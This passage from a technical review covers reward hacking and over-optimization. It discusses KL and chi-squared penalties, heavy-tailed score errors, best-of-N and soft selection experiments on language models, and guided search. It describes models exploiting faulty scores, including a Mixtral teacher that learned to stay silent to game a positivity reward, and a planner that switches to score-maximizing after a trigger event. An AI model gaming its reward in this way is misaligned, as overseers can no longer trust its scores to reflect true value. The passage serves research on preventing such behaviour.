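The danger therefore depends on how fast scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the worst case, in which errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. They proved that some policies then get arbitrarily high average scores with almost no KL divergence from the base distribution, but no more true value than that distribution.

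The construction makes plans with enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose the planner raises the frequency of plans with errors above $t$ to $10/t$. Each such error adds at least $t$ points to the score, so the average rises by about 10 points or more. The table shows the penalty if the original chance of such an error was $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Error above | New frequency | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
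|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the planner can always reduce the penalty further by using larger and rarer errors. It behaves normally almost all the time, so average true value barely changes. With the light tail, large errors are so rare that the penalty eventually stops falling, and gaining 10 points incurs a penalty of at least 7.6 nats.

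The exponential formula fails under heavy tails because its normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite at every temperature. A language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many answers, so its scores have a highest value and are not strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still count them as heavy-tailed in practice if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them. The researchers thought it more likely that, under a fixed penalty weight, both the score and the divergence would grow very large, possibly along with true value. They were more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a target level. There, a model that adopts more extreme exploits must diverge less elsewhere, and it can do so with the least loss of score by no longer improving its ordinary answers.

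Bounding the score would prevent the problem but can introduce another error. Investment returns really are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading system's capped reward would not reflect the full size of the largest gains and losses.

Drawing at random from plans above a score threshold does not restore the lost benefit either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the accepted plans returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's cap on harm would still hold, but making the quantilizer more selective would bring no benefit.

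### When the tails are light

The penalty can work when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that in that case, if true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Independence between error and true value is essential. In one example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for plans more than one unit from the average. Plans within one unit have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans with large positive errors, because excellent plans are scored exactly. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass it falls back to zero.

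El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier compared the tails of the errors with those of true value, assuming that error and true value are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the findings. If only the errors have heavy tails, optimization stops helping, and the problem gets worse as the tail gets heavier. If only true value has heavy tails, a high score remains a good sign. If both do, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

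If true value and error both have light tails, the score gradually loses its correlation with true value among the top scorers, but true value keeps rising with the score. Suppose the two follow independent bell curves, with a variance of 4 for true value and 1 for error. Among very high scorers, each extra point of score comes with about 0.8 points of true value on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that a heavier tail is not always worse. In their example, large errors occur mostly in plans with little true value. The average true value of plans scoring above $m$ falls roughly as $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling $m$ cuts that average to a quarter when $b=3$ and to an eighth when $b=4$. Large errors are rarer when the tail is lighter, so a large error is stronger evidence that the plan is bad.

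Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies to language models. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. Only the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

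Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for strings with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, so it would be a very poor exploit. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. They suspected that the errors in reward models depend on quality, because other researchers had found that heavy optimization against those models lowers true quality.

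### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty also assumes that the base distribution is worth staying close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can diverge only slightly from a model that imitates people and still behave in ways those people never would.

Suppose an experienced driver never takes the market street, but an imitation learned from records gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 because the records cannot rule it out. The imitation is still excellent by the usual standard. A planner that always takes that street is infinitely far from the driver, who gives it zero probability, but only 11.5 nats from the imitation, so a limit of 12 nats from the imitation would permit this planner.

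Their main theorem concerns new situations. It uses an idealized Bayesian imitator that assigns a weight to every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Suppose the records contain no snowy days. For each program that fits the driver's behaviour, another behaves the same way until the first snow and then maximizes the score. Both fit the records equally well, so the imitator gives the first more weight only because it is shorter.

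If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A planner can therefore wait for snow and then switch to pursuing the score, for a total penalty of about 20 bits (14 nats) however long it continues. Once the records include snowy days, snow no longer works as a trigger, but some other simple event will not have happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

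The argument assumes that a short program can find plans with nearly the highest score, and that those plans are harmful. It also assumes that the planner is capable enough to recognize them, and that the limit on divergence over its lifetime is loose enough to allow the switch. No real system can run the idealized imitator, though Cohen and colleagues think that increasingly careful learning systems may also be slow to rule things out.

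They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation. Another copy played the teacher and was trained with a reward that rose as the student's replies became more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher's divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent, which led the student to stay silent too. The teacher used most of the budget early, and staying silent after that used almost no more of it. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version in about 89 percent of comparisons, and above the 10-nat version in about 85 percent.

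A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always behave in a way that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers are persistently silent even that often. They acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether the best plans are simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. But it showed that maintaining a simple habit uses little of the budget. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies was about the same with 10 nats and higher with 20, even though the budget per word was smaller.

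Cohen and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any reasonably plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the planner asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among those considered, any limit on divergence from this imitator also limits divergence from the person. An action the person would never take then gets zero probability, so the planner can't take it under any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues proved elsewhere that requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

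### A steeper penalty, applied to where the system ends up

Other measures of distance lead to different behaviour. One is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any group of plans. Cohen and colleagues proved that a planner with a limit on this distance raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected score, even if its base distribution is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 10 percent, the van would take the top-scoring route on an extra 10 percent of days.

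Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommended the chi-squared divergence, which averages how many times likelier each plan has become, without taking a logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right).$$

For a planner that always picks a 1-in-100,000 plan, the chi-squared divergence is 99,999, whereas the KL divergence is 11.5. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 316 here. In the earlier example with one exploit plan, this penalty with a weight of 1 would prevent any shift toward the exploit until its lead exceeded about 316 points. Under the KL penalty, a lead of 11.5 points was enough to give the exploit even odds. A large enough error could still overcome the chi-squared penalty, though, because it sets no hard limit on the shift.

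The square root comes from a guarantee. Suppose that under the base distribution, score and true value have a correlation of $r$. Let $\Delta s$ be the planner's improvement in average score and $\Delta v$ its improvement in average true value, each measured in standard deviations of the base distribution. Provided that the planner never does anything the base distribution rules out,

$$\Delta v\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta s-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

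The bound also applies to a quantilizer, whose chi-squared divergence is $1/q-1$. If scores follow a bell curve and $r=0.8$, sampling from the top fifth raises the average score by 1.4 standard deviations and is guaranteed to raise true value by at least 0.25. Sampling from the top tenth raises the score by 1.75, but the bound falls to about −0.06, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues also based the penalty on how often the system ends up in each situation, instead of the usual comparison of action probabilities in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy's actions stayed close to normal because it gave only slightly less insulin each time, but the patient's glucose eventually moved far outside the healthy range. The distinction doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives a single answer, because no later situations follow from that answer.

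They tested the penalties on five tasks, each with a faulty score. In the traffic task, for example, the score was average speed, and self-driving cars could raise it by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Original behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
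| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every penalty avoided the collapse that occurred without one. The KL penalty on actions gave almost no improvement over the original behaviour in the pandemic task and none in the insulin task. In those two tasks, what the penalty compared mattered more than which formula it used, since a KL penalty on situations and actions also reached −48.9 for insulin, and one on situations alone had the best pandemic result, −10.24. However, the researchers reported each method's result at its best penalty weight, judged by true reward. Designers who cannot measure true reward would have to guess that weight, although the chi-squared penalties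 worked over a wider range of weights.

### Stopping before true value falls

A designer can also start with weak optimization and strengthen it only up to a point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how true reward changes as optimization strengthens. They used small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees, with pairs of true and faulty rewards, and gradually made the agent's choices less random, which amounts to lowering a temperature. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

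Their explanation is geometric. In a simple example, a van driver is idle for part of the day, and the score depends heavily on speed and only a little on care, while true value depends on both. At first the driver can improve both by using the idle time. Once no idle time remains, the score can rise further only if the driver gives up care for speed, and true value may fall. In general, all the agent's possible ways of behaving form a many-sided shape. Optimization moves in a straight line toward higher scores until it reaches a face of the shape, then continues along that face in a direction that may be worse for true value.

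Each such turn also slows further progress, and their stopping rule relies on this slowdown. The designers choose $\theta$, the largest angle they believe could separate the score's direction from that of true value. Training stops when the increase in score per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times the highest possible rate, which is half the highest rate when $\theta$ is 30 degrees. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within $\theta$ of the score would begin to fall.

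The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They lost this much because the rule stops early to protect against a fall in any of the possible true rewards, and most of them would have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than the designers assumed, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The method also needs an estimate of how often the agent visits each situation, which is hard to compute in large environments.

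### Recent tests on language models

Tests of the ordinary KL penalty have given mixed results on how much it helps. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), increasing the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answers. Capping the reward had a similar effect, as the bound for limited scores would suggest.

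*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit. The researchers trained four versions of an eight-billion-parameter model against a weaker AI judge, each with a different penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1, and evaluated them with a stronger judge. All four exploited the weaker judge about as much as a version trained with no penalty.

A penalty can also preserve the original model's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined training in which a checker accepts both correct answers and exploits. In one setting, ordinary training made exploits less common among the accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, because the penalty pulled the model back toward its original mix of correct answers and exploits.

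Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics with known answers. They propose penalizing sharp peaks in the reward instead. An exploit, they reason, often depends on a narrow detail, such as unusual formatting that makes an AI judge accept a wrong answer. If a small change to the model would change the reward steeply, the model may be approaching such an exploit. Their method steers training toward regions where the reward is flatter, without requiring the model to stay near its starting point.

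The method outperformed a KL penalty in experiments with human preferences, rule-based mathematics rewards and AI judges. Its theory assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have, and a true reward that changes smoothly. The theory also does not rule out broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong. If the map wrongly shows every street near the market as open, many similar routes will have the same inflated score, and there may be no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

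## Experiments with language models that pick among many samples

When developers train a language model against a score, the candidates and the way of choosing among them change together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a bad result. In best-of-N, the model stays fixed and every answer is an independent draw from it, so researchers vary only the number of answers $N$ and the rule that picks one. They can draw thousands of answers to a question once and try every rule on the same answers. They also know the KL divergence of best-of-N exactly, because it depends only on $N$.

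The experiments still need a true value to compare with the score. Most get it from mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, or from a larger reward model that stands in for human judges.

### Early results

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, scored them. The verifier was trained only on whether solutions reached the correct final answer. With a six-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. The researchers attributed the decline to larger pools containing more wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

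*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) gives an example of a checker missing an error. In one problem, Sara earns \$4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. A language model checking a solution copied this condition word for word, then approved the solution even though it counted pay for every mowing.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried taking the most common final answer among several of the verifier's top-ranked solutions, which worked better than taking the top solution's answer.

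This vote is a softened choice because the top scorer can lose. Suppose the top-ranked solution wrongly gives 50. Of the next nine, four give the correct answer, 45, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. Argmax returns 50, an even draw from the ten is right 40 percent of the time, and the vote always returns 45. Voting works because correct solutions agree with each other, while mistakes often don't. If five of the ten had made the same mistake, the vote would always have returned it, while an even draw would still have been right 40 percent of the time. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for numbers but usually not for essays.

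Large models now solve nearly all of GSM8K by voting, without a checker. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports that three models with 24 to 72 billion parameters reached 96.9 percent accuracy by voting among four solutions. At least one of the four was correct 99.0 percent of the time, so no selection rule could have added more than 2.1 points. The experiments below used smaller models, which leave more room for a selection rule to help or hurt.

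*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the most detailed early measurements. Human judgments of so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true value. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. Next, they ran best-of-$N$ using the smaller models to score the answers. As $N$ grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell.

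A simple formula described the curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which corresponds to about 148 samples. At 60,000 samples, about 400 times as many, the gain has fallen by only about a third, to 0.66. It would not reach zero until about 24 million samples.

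Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Changing the model that wrote the answers made less difference. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter model as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Under their assumptions, random noise in the score would have slowed the gains without reversing them. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods.

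### Soft best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* formally defines this rise and fall at inference time, the stage at which a trained model produces answers. The definition applies to selection methods with a setting, such as $N$, that increases both the average score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some point in the setting's range, true value falls while the average score and KL divergence keep rising. The paper calls that point the hacking threshold.

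The paper proves that for best-of-N and some related methods, average true value has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The theorem therefore doesn't show that hacking is inevitable, although the paper calls it that. If there is a peak, it is the only one, so it is easier to find.

To soften the choice, the paper uses soft best-of-n. The planner draws $n$ answers and picks answer $x_i$ with probability

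$$\frac{e^{\lambda s(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s(x_j)}}.$$

This is temperature sampling within a batch, where $\lambda$ is one divided by the temperature. At $\lambda=0$ the pick is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

The paper's analysis replaces raw scores with percentile ranks from 0 to 1, which removes a weakness of temperature sampling. An exploit plan that leads every other plan by 20 points has an enormous advantage in raw score but almost none in rank. With $n=50$ and $\lambda=5$, the very highest scorers are nearly 5 times as likely to be picked as under the base distribution, compared with 50 times for best-of-50. But the average pick falls to about the 80th percentile, from about the 98th for best-of-50. A quantilizer with the same limit on the highest scorers would average about the 90th.

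The best $\lambda$ depends on how far the score can be trusted. For exponential sampling, the effect of a small increase in $\lambda$ on the average true value $v$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[v]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(v,s).$$

The covariance is positive if higher scores still go with higher true value among the answers the rule now tends to pick, and a larger $\lambda$ then helps. The covariance is zero at the hacking threshold. The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for this threshold using a sample of answers with known true values. Designers need to collect the sample only once, for example from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.

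In a controlled test, the language model Pythia-1.4B wrote 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. The score equalled the true value except among the top-scoring responses, where the researchers reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. The reversal should start to do harm at about that point, because a batch of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one response from the top 5 percent.

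A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model supplied the true values, and small reward models with 44 million parameters supplied the scores. In some runs, a quarter of the small models' training labels were deliberately wrong. Where hacking appeared, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ reached the peak true value and avoided the decline, but ordinary best-of-N could also avoid it with the right $N$. When the score was misleading from the start, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the score.

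### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much damage an imperfect score can do. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the score's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. Their average error is therefore at most

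$$\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit on the loss is 0.1 for 4 samples and 0.5 for 100. At 400 samples the limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer restricts anything. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

With too few samples, however, the batch may contain no good answer, so the number of samples, $N$, has to be both large enough to find good answers and small enough to avoid errors. Huang and colleagues proved that in the worst case, even the best $N$ leaves a loss of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a better rule can reduce it to about $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001 when $\varepsilon=0.001$.

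Their better rule gives each answer the probability

$$P(x)=Q(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s(x)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

with the cutoff $c$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the exact solution for a planner that maximizes its average score minus a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta$. They call the rule pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that a high score on an unusual answer is a mistake.

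Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.02$. The cutoff is then 0.8, so the planner never picks an answer that scores below that. An answer at 0.9 becomes 5 times as likely as before, and one at 1.0 becomes 10 times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer also makes answers at most 10 times as likely, but its average score is slightly higher, at 0.95 instead of 0.93.

To apply the pessimistic rule, the planner draws a batch of answers, estimates the cutoff from it, and then accepts or rejects each answer in turn, with a probability that depends on its score. More samples make the approximation more accurate without raising the cap. Imitating exponential sampling this way can take far more samples. With a score range of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, it takes roughly 22,000 samples, compared with roughly 10 for the pessimistic rule.

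Huang and colleagues tested the rule with several small language models, drawing about 20,000 answers to each question. The table gives results for Mistral-7B with $N=8{,}192$ on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single random answer.

| Reward model, smallest first | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
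|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than picking one at random, while the pessimistic rule was better than random. With the strongest reward model, plain best-of-N won by more than ten points on both tests. Huang and colleagues looked closely at one GSM8K question, using answers from a different language model, and found that ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers. If none of the top-ranked plans is an exploit, softening only gives up some of the benefit.

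The comparison also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers used the $\beta$ that gave the best accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers, but kept $N$ fixed at 8,192. When they tuned $N$ as well, the two rules performed about equally, as their theory predicts for questions with right-or-wrong answers. They expected a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof.

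### Whether best-of-N is optimal

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. The earlier paper judged answers by their average true value, while the later one uses the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a random answer from the same model, with ties counting as half.

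Sriraman and Block also measure the score's accuracy by how often it misranks two ordinary answers. They argue that this suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. Best-of-N uses only the ranking too, so multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the chosen answer. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is as good as any method that samples and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor. They did not run experiments.

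The two results are compatible, because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. For example, a planner that beats a random answer 95 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 5 percent has a higher win rate than one that wins 90 percent of the time and loses with answers only slightly worse than average. The earlier proof against best-of-N relied on large errors in rare answers, and Sriraman and Block point out that such errors barely affect the win rate. Win rate may be an acceptable measure for choosing between chatbot replies of similar quality, but for a planner with rare exploit plans, it leaves out the harm that softening is supposed to prevent.

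Even by win rate, best-of-N gets worse when $N$ is too large, so Sriraman and Block proposed a variant. It maximizes the average score minus the penalty

$$R_{\max}\sum_x \max\bigl(0,\ P(x)-M\,Q(x)\bigr),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and $M$ is a limit set by the designers. The penalty applies only to answers that become more than $M$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Going past that limit can never gain more score than it loses to the penalty. The best rule under this penalty is therefore a quantilizer with $q=1/M$, which Taylor had derived from a game against an adversary.

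Sriraman and Block describe this variant as provably free of reward hacking, meaning that its guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows. The variant can still choose exploit plans. If the score misranks a share $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ of ordinary pairs, the bound on the loss includes a term proportional to $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. If the score is wrong about one pair in 20, no useful guarantee remains by $M = 20$. The designers still have to choose $M$. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the main method where a drop in performance at large $N$ doesn't matter.

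They also proved that the earlier pessimistic rule can have a far larger loss in win rate than their variant. Each rule suits the measure of success its authors chose, so designers have to decide how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary mistake before choosing a rule.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Capping every answer's probability treats all rare answers alike, including good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lowered the scores of answers that looked unfamiliar. They then picked the answer with the highest adjusted score, so their method doesn't soften the final choice.

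To measure familiarity, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity as it read ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is low on answers like those it was trained on and high on unusual ones, so the error can serve as the penalty. Training the network requires only questions and the language model's own answers, without labels for which answers are correct.

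They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, but also tested the method on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N=512$.

| Test | Score alone, best N / 512 | Penalty alone, best N / 512 | Score and penalty, best N / 512 |
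|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined method scored 9.6 points higher than plain argmax at 512 answers, and 3.3 points higher when each method used its best $N$. On the other two tests, the penalty alone did better than the combined method. Yu and colleagues concluded that the reward model had become unreliable on these harder problems, so choosing the most familiar answer worked better than relying on the model's score.

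In one of their examples, David does 100 pounds of laundry, Sarah does 400, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. A long, step-by-step answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th to first.

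The long answer also ignored an instruction about how to present the final number, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for the usual format. That preference is useful in a mathematics test but might not help detect an exploit plan written in the same format.

Accuracy also depends on the weight of the penalty. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5 percent when the penalty had a fifth of the total weight and 81.0 percent when it had four-fifths. The network learns without correct answers, but the researchers needed them to compare these weights.

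### Fewer samples or a softer rule

Designers who have enough true values to set $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $M$ can also use them to find a good $N$, and drawing fewer samples takes less compute. The largest gains in these experiments were over best-of-$N$ at a value of $N$ where it was already over-optimizing. The pessimistic rule had little or no advantage over best-of-$N$ at its best $N$.

The best $N$ varies from question to question. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, four samples will include a correct answer 94 percent of the time, and hundreds more mostly add chances of picking a wrong answer that scores well. If it is right only once in 200 attempts, four samples will almost always all be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that designers may be unable to tell where over-optimization begins for a particular question.

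A fixed cap doesn't solve this. If the model gets a question right once in 200 attempts, a planner with $M=10$ can get it right at most 5 percent of the time, however many answers it draws. The cap is a different compromise, but designers no longer have to worry that extra computing power will make the answers worse, which is useful when a system's computing budget grows after testing.

### Rare disasters and longer tasks

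Every wrong answer in these tests loses one mark, whether the error is a slip in arithmetic or something much worse. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of rare disasters, and tests of this size would probably miss them. The experiments support the claim that softening can prevent a bad score from lowering average performance. The evidence on rare and extreme harms comes from theorems about caps, and these tests hardly check the assumptions of those theorems.

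Each test also ends after a single answer. A planner on a long task makes many choices, and its earlier actions affect later ones. None of these experiments measured how small risks add up over such a task.

Finally, the models wrote each answer without seeing the scores of the others. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formula might fail for systems that can. Random sampling also rarely produces very unusual exploits, which a search that learns from its earlier scores might find much sooner.

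## Search that is guided by the score

In best-of-N, the planner uses scores only after it has generated all the candidates. Many planners instead use guided search, in which they score some plans, use the scores to decide which plans to generate next, and repeat. Guided search can find excellent plans in far fewer attempts than random sampling, but it can find exploit plans just as quickly. By the time the planner makes its final choice, most of the pool may depend on the same error in the score.

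### Building a bad route one leg at a time

Suppose a van's route has five legs, and one in ten of the possible paths for each leg goes through the pedestrian market. The error in the map gives every market path a shorter predicted time than any path that avoids the market. One in 100,000 random routes uses the market on all five legs, so the best of 100 random routes does so about 0.1 percent of the time.

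Now let the planner score 100 routes in five rounds. It tries 20 random paths for the first leg and keeps the best, then does the same for each of the other legs. The chance that the finished route uses the market on all five legs is

$$\left(1-0.9^{20}\right)^5\approx 52\%.$$

That makes the route about 52,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Best-of-100 can make a plan at most 100 times as likely, but that limit applies when the draws are independent and each is a complete route.

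Softening only the last step does little because, as with the pick among the best 20 routes, the search has already done most of the selecting. The last 20 routes the planner scores differ only in their fifth leg, so a random pick among them still uses the market on all of the first four legs 60 percent of the time.

Softening every round works much better. If the planner picks at random from the best four paths in each batch of 20, the chance of five market legs falls to 2.7 percent. That is still about 2,700 times the base rate, because each round can make a path up to five times as likely, and these factors multiply.

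Guided search has this advantage only if partial exploits also raise the score. If the error affected only routes that used the market on all five legs, the earlier rounds would not steer the search toward market paths.

### Tree search and visit counts

Game-playing programs are useful for studying guided search because researchers can change one part of a program and count how many more games it loses. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned all three games by playing against itself. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6.

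AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations. A neural network gives each move a prior, the probability of playing it before any search, and gives each position a value, an estimate of the game's result. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The program then includes the network's value for that position in the running average of every move along the way.

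At each step, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$s(a)+c\,Q(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}.$$

Here $s(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $Q(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is how often the search has visited it, and $N$ is the total number of visits. The designers choose the constant $c$. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, and it shrinks as their visits accumulate. Moves with high average values therefore get most of the visits.

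Here is an example with three moves, 1,000 visits and $c=1$:

| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.32 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The visits settle where the totals are about equal. Move A's value is only 0.10 higher than move B's, but A has 11 times as many visits. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes this concentration of visits as the reason the search improves on the network's own choice of moves.

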